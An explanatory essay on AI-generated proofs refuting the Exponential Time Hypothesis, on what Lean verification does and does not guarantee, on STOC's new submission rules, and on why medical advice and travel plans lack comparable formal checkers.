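In October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n statements can each be made true or false so that every requirement on a list is met. Each requirement names up to three of the statements, or their opposites, and at least one of those must hold. One example is colouring whole numbers red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. Trying every combination of true and false takes about 2ⁿ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who introduced the hypothesis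 in 1999, conjectured that no algorithm could do fundamentally better, and that each would need at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Apart from a smaller factor, the new algorithm takes 2 to the power of at most a constant times

n × log log n / √log n

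steps. The hypothesis fails because the fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below any fixed c. It shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when n is 65,536, and it reaches one half only when n is 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. The result is a major one in theory, but the formula alone promises no faster SAT solvers.

OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics. An author states a theorem in Lean and supplies a proof, and a program checks that every step follows from definitions and earlier results under fixed rules of logic. The result of the check doesn't depend on whether a person or a network wrote the proof, or on how they found it. A proof, unlike a chain of thought, can therefore serve its purpose without reflecting the computation that produced it.

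The checker can also handle proofs too long for anyone to read. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by and for mathematicians who use Lean, describes a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic generated. The writer's computer ran out of memory, but a machine with 96 processor cores completed the check.

People still have to read the statement of the theorem. Xena gives the example of a statement resembling Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but Lean counts 0 as a whole number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and no proof of it would pass. A contradictory condition could be harder to notice. If the statement required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean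 would accept a very short proof of it.

Some statements are much longer. An AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. OpenAI had also released hundreds of other mathematical papers that month. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't said that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it did.

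Lean has had a bug that could make it accept a false proof, but Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) describes mistakes in translating a theorem into Lean as the real issue. For the hypothesis itself, the Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper does, so anyone who wants the paper's exact formula has to rely on its written proof.

### What a correct proof leaves unexplained

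A checker can confirm that every step of a proof is valid without showing why the proof works. Mathematicians knew this long before AI wrote proofs. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student in 1985 on a manuscript by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He really understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

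Fortnow also admits that he gave up on fully understanding some famous proofs and trusted their authors instead. A proof from a network may have no such author. Anthropic published its own refutation of the hypothesis, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, writing 14 million tokens with no human input, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The site that hosts the paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts". In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI likewise describes its manuscripts as "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding.

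Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted versions of the proof that gave up the best bounds for simplicity. A month later, Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. People could do this because a proof, unlike a table of weights, is written in terms that mathematicians already share. A simpler proof explains the theorem, but it doesn't show how the model came up with the algorithm or which problems it would fail on.

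The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed their rules for 2027 because they expected papers whose authors couldn't explain them. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools have made it much easier to solve an important open problem without understanding the problem, its area or the reasons for studying it. Each author may now submit at most five papers, and the conference makes submissions public under the authors' names. STOC also requires every listed author to be human.

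STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author of each paper to record a 20- to 30-minute talk covering the main ideas and the intuition behind the proofs. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides but must give the talk themselves. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits.

The previous two conferences drew about 800 submissions each. The organisers thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and STOC's public list showed 1,665. These numbers don't measure how many authors failed to understand their own papers. The rules are better evidence, because a committee of 99 researchers adopted them after long debate and despite some burden on themselves, but they show only what the committee feared, not how often it happened. A recorded talk is also an imperfect test, since listeners can't interrupt with a question as Fortnow's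 adviser did.

### Why advice and plans have no such checker

A proof checker works because people can state exactly what a proof has to establish. Marra and colleagues note that a symbolic check can guarantee only that a system meets its formal specification, and that a system can meet it without doing what its users wanted. For most of what people ask a language model to do, nobody knows how to write the specification.

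A program that checks medical advice needs a definition of acceptable treatment, and specialists don't always agree on one. The specialists who evaluated MYCIN split evenly over whether its prescription for one meningitis patient needed a second drug. Anyone writing a program to check that prescription would have had to settle the disagreement first.

A plan also depends on events that haven't happened yet. A program can check whether the trains in a travel plan run on the right days and whether each connection leaves ten minutes to change, but not whether the trains will be on time or whether a tired traveller would rather stay another night. A program could also simulate delays, but someone would then have to check the simulation against real trains.

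Partial checks are still useful. A program could apply MYCIN's rule to a chatbot's answers and stop it from recommending tetracycline for a seven-year-old, even if the program's developers didn't know why the model had suggested the drug. But the program would catch only the mistakes that someone had thought to write a rule about. To write rules covering more of medicine, the developers would have to go back to the experts and ask them about difficult cases one at a time.
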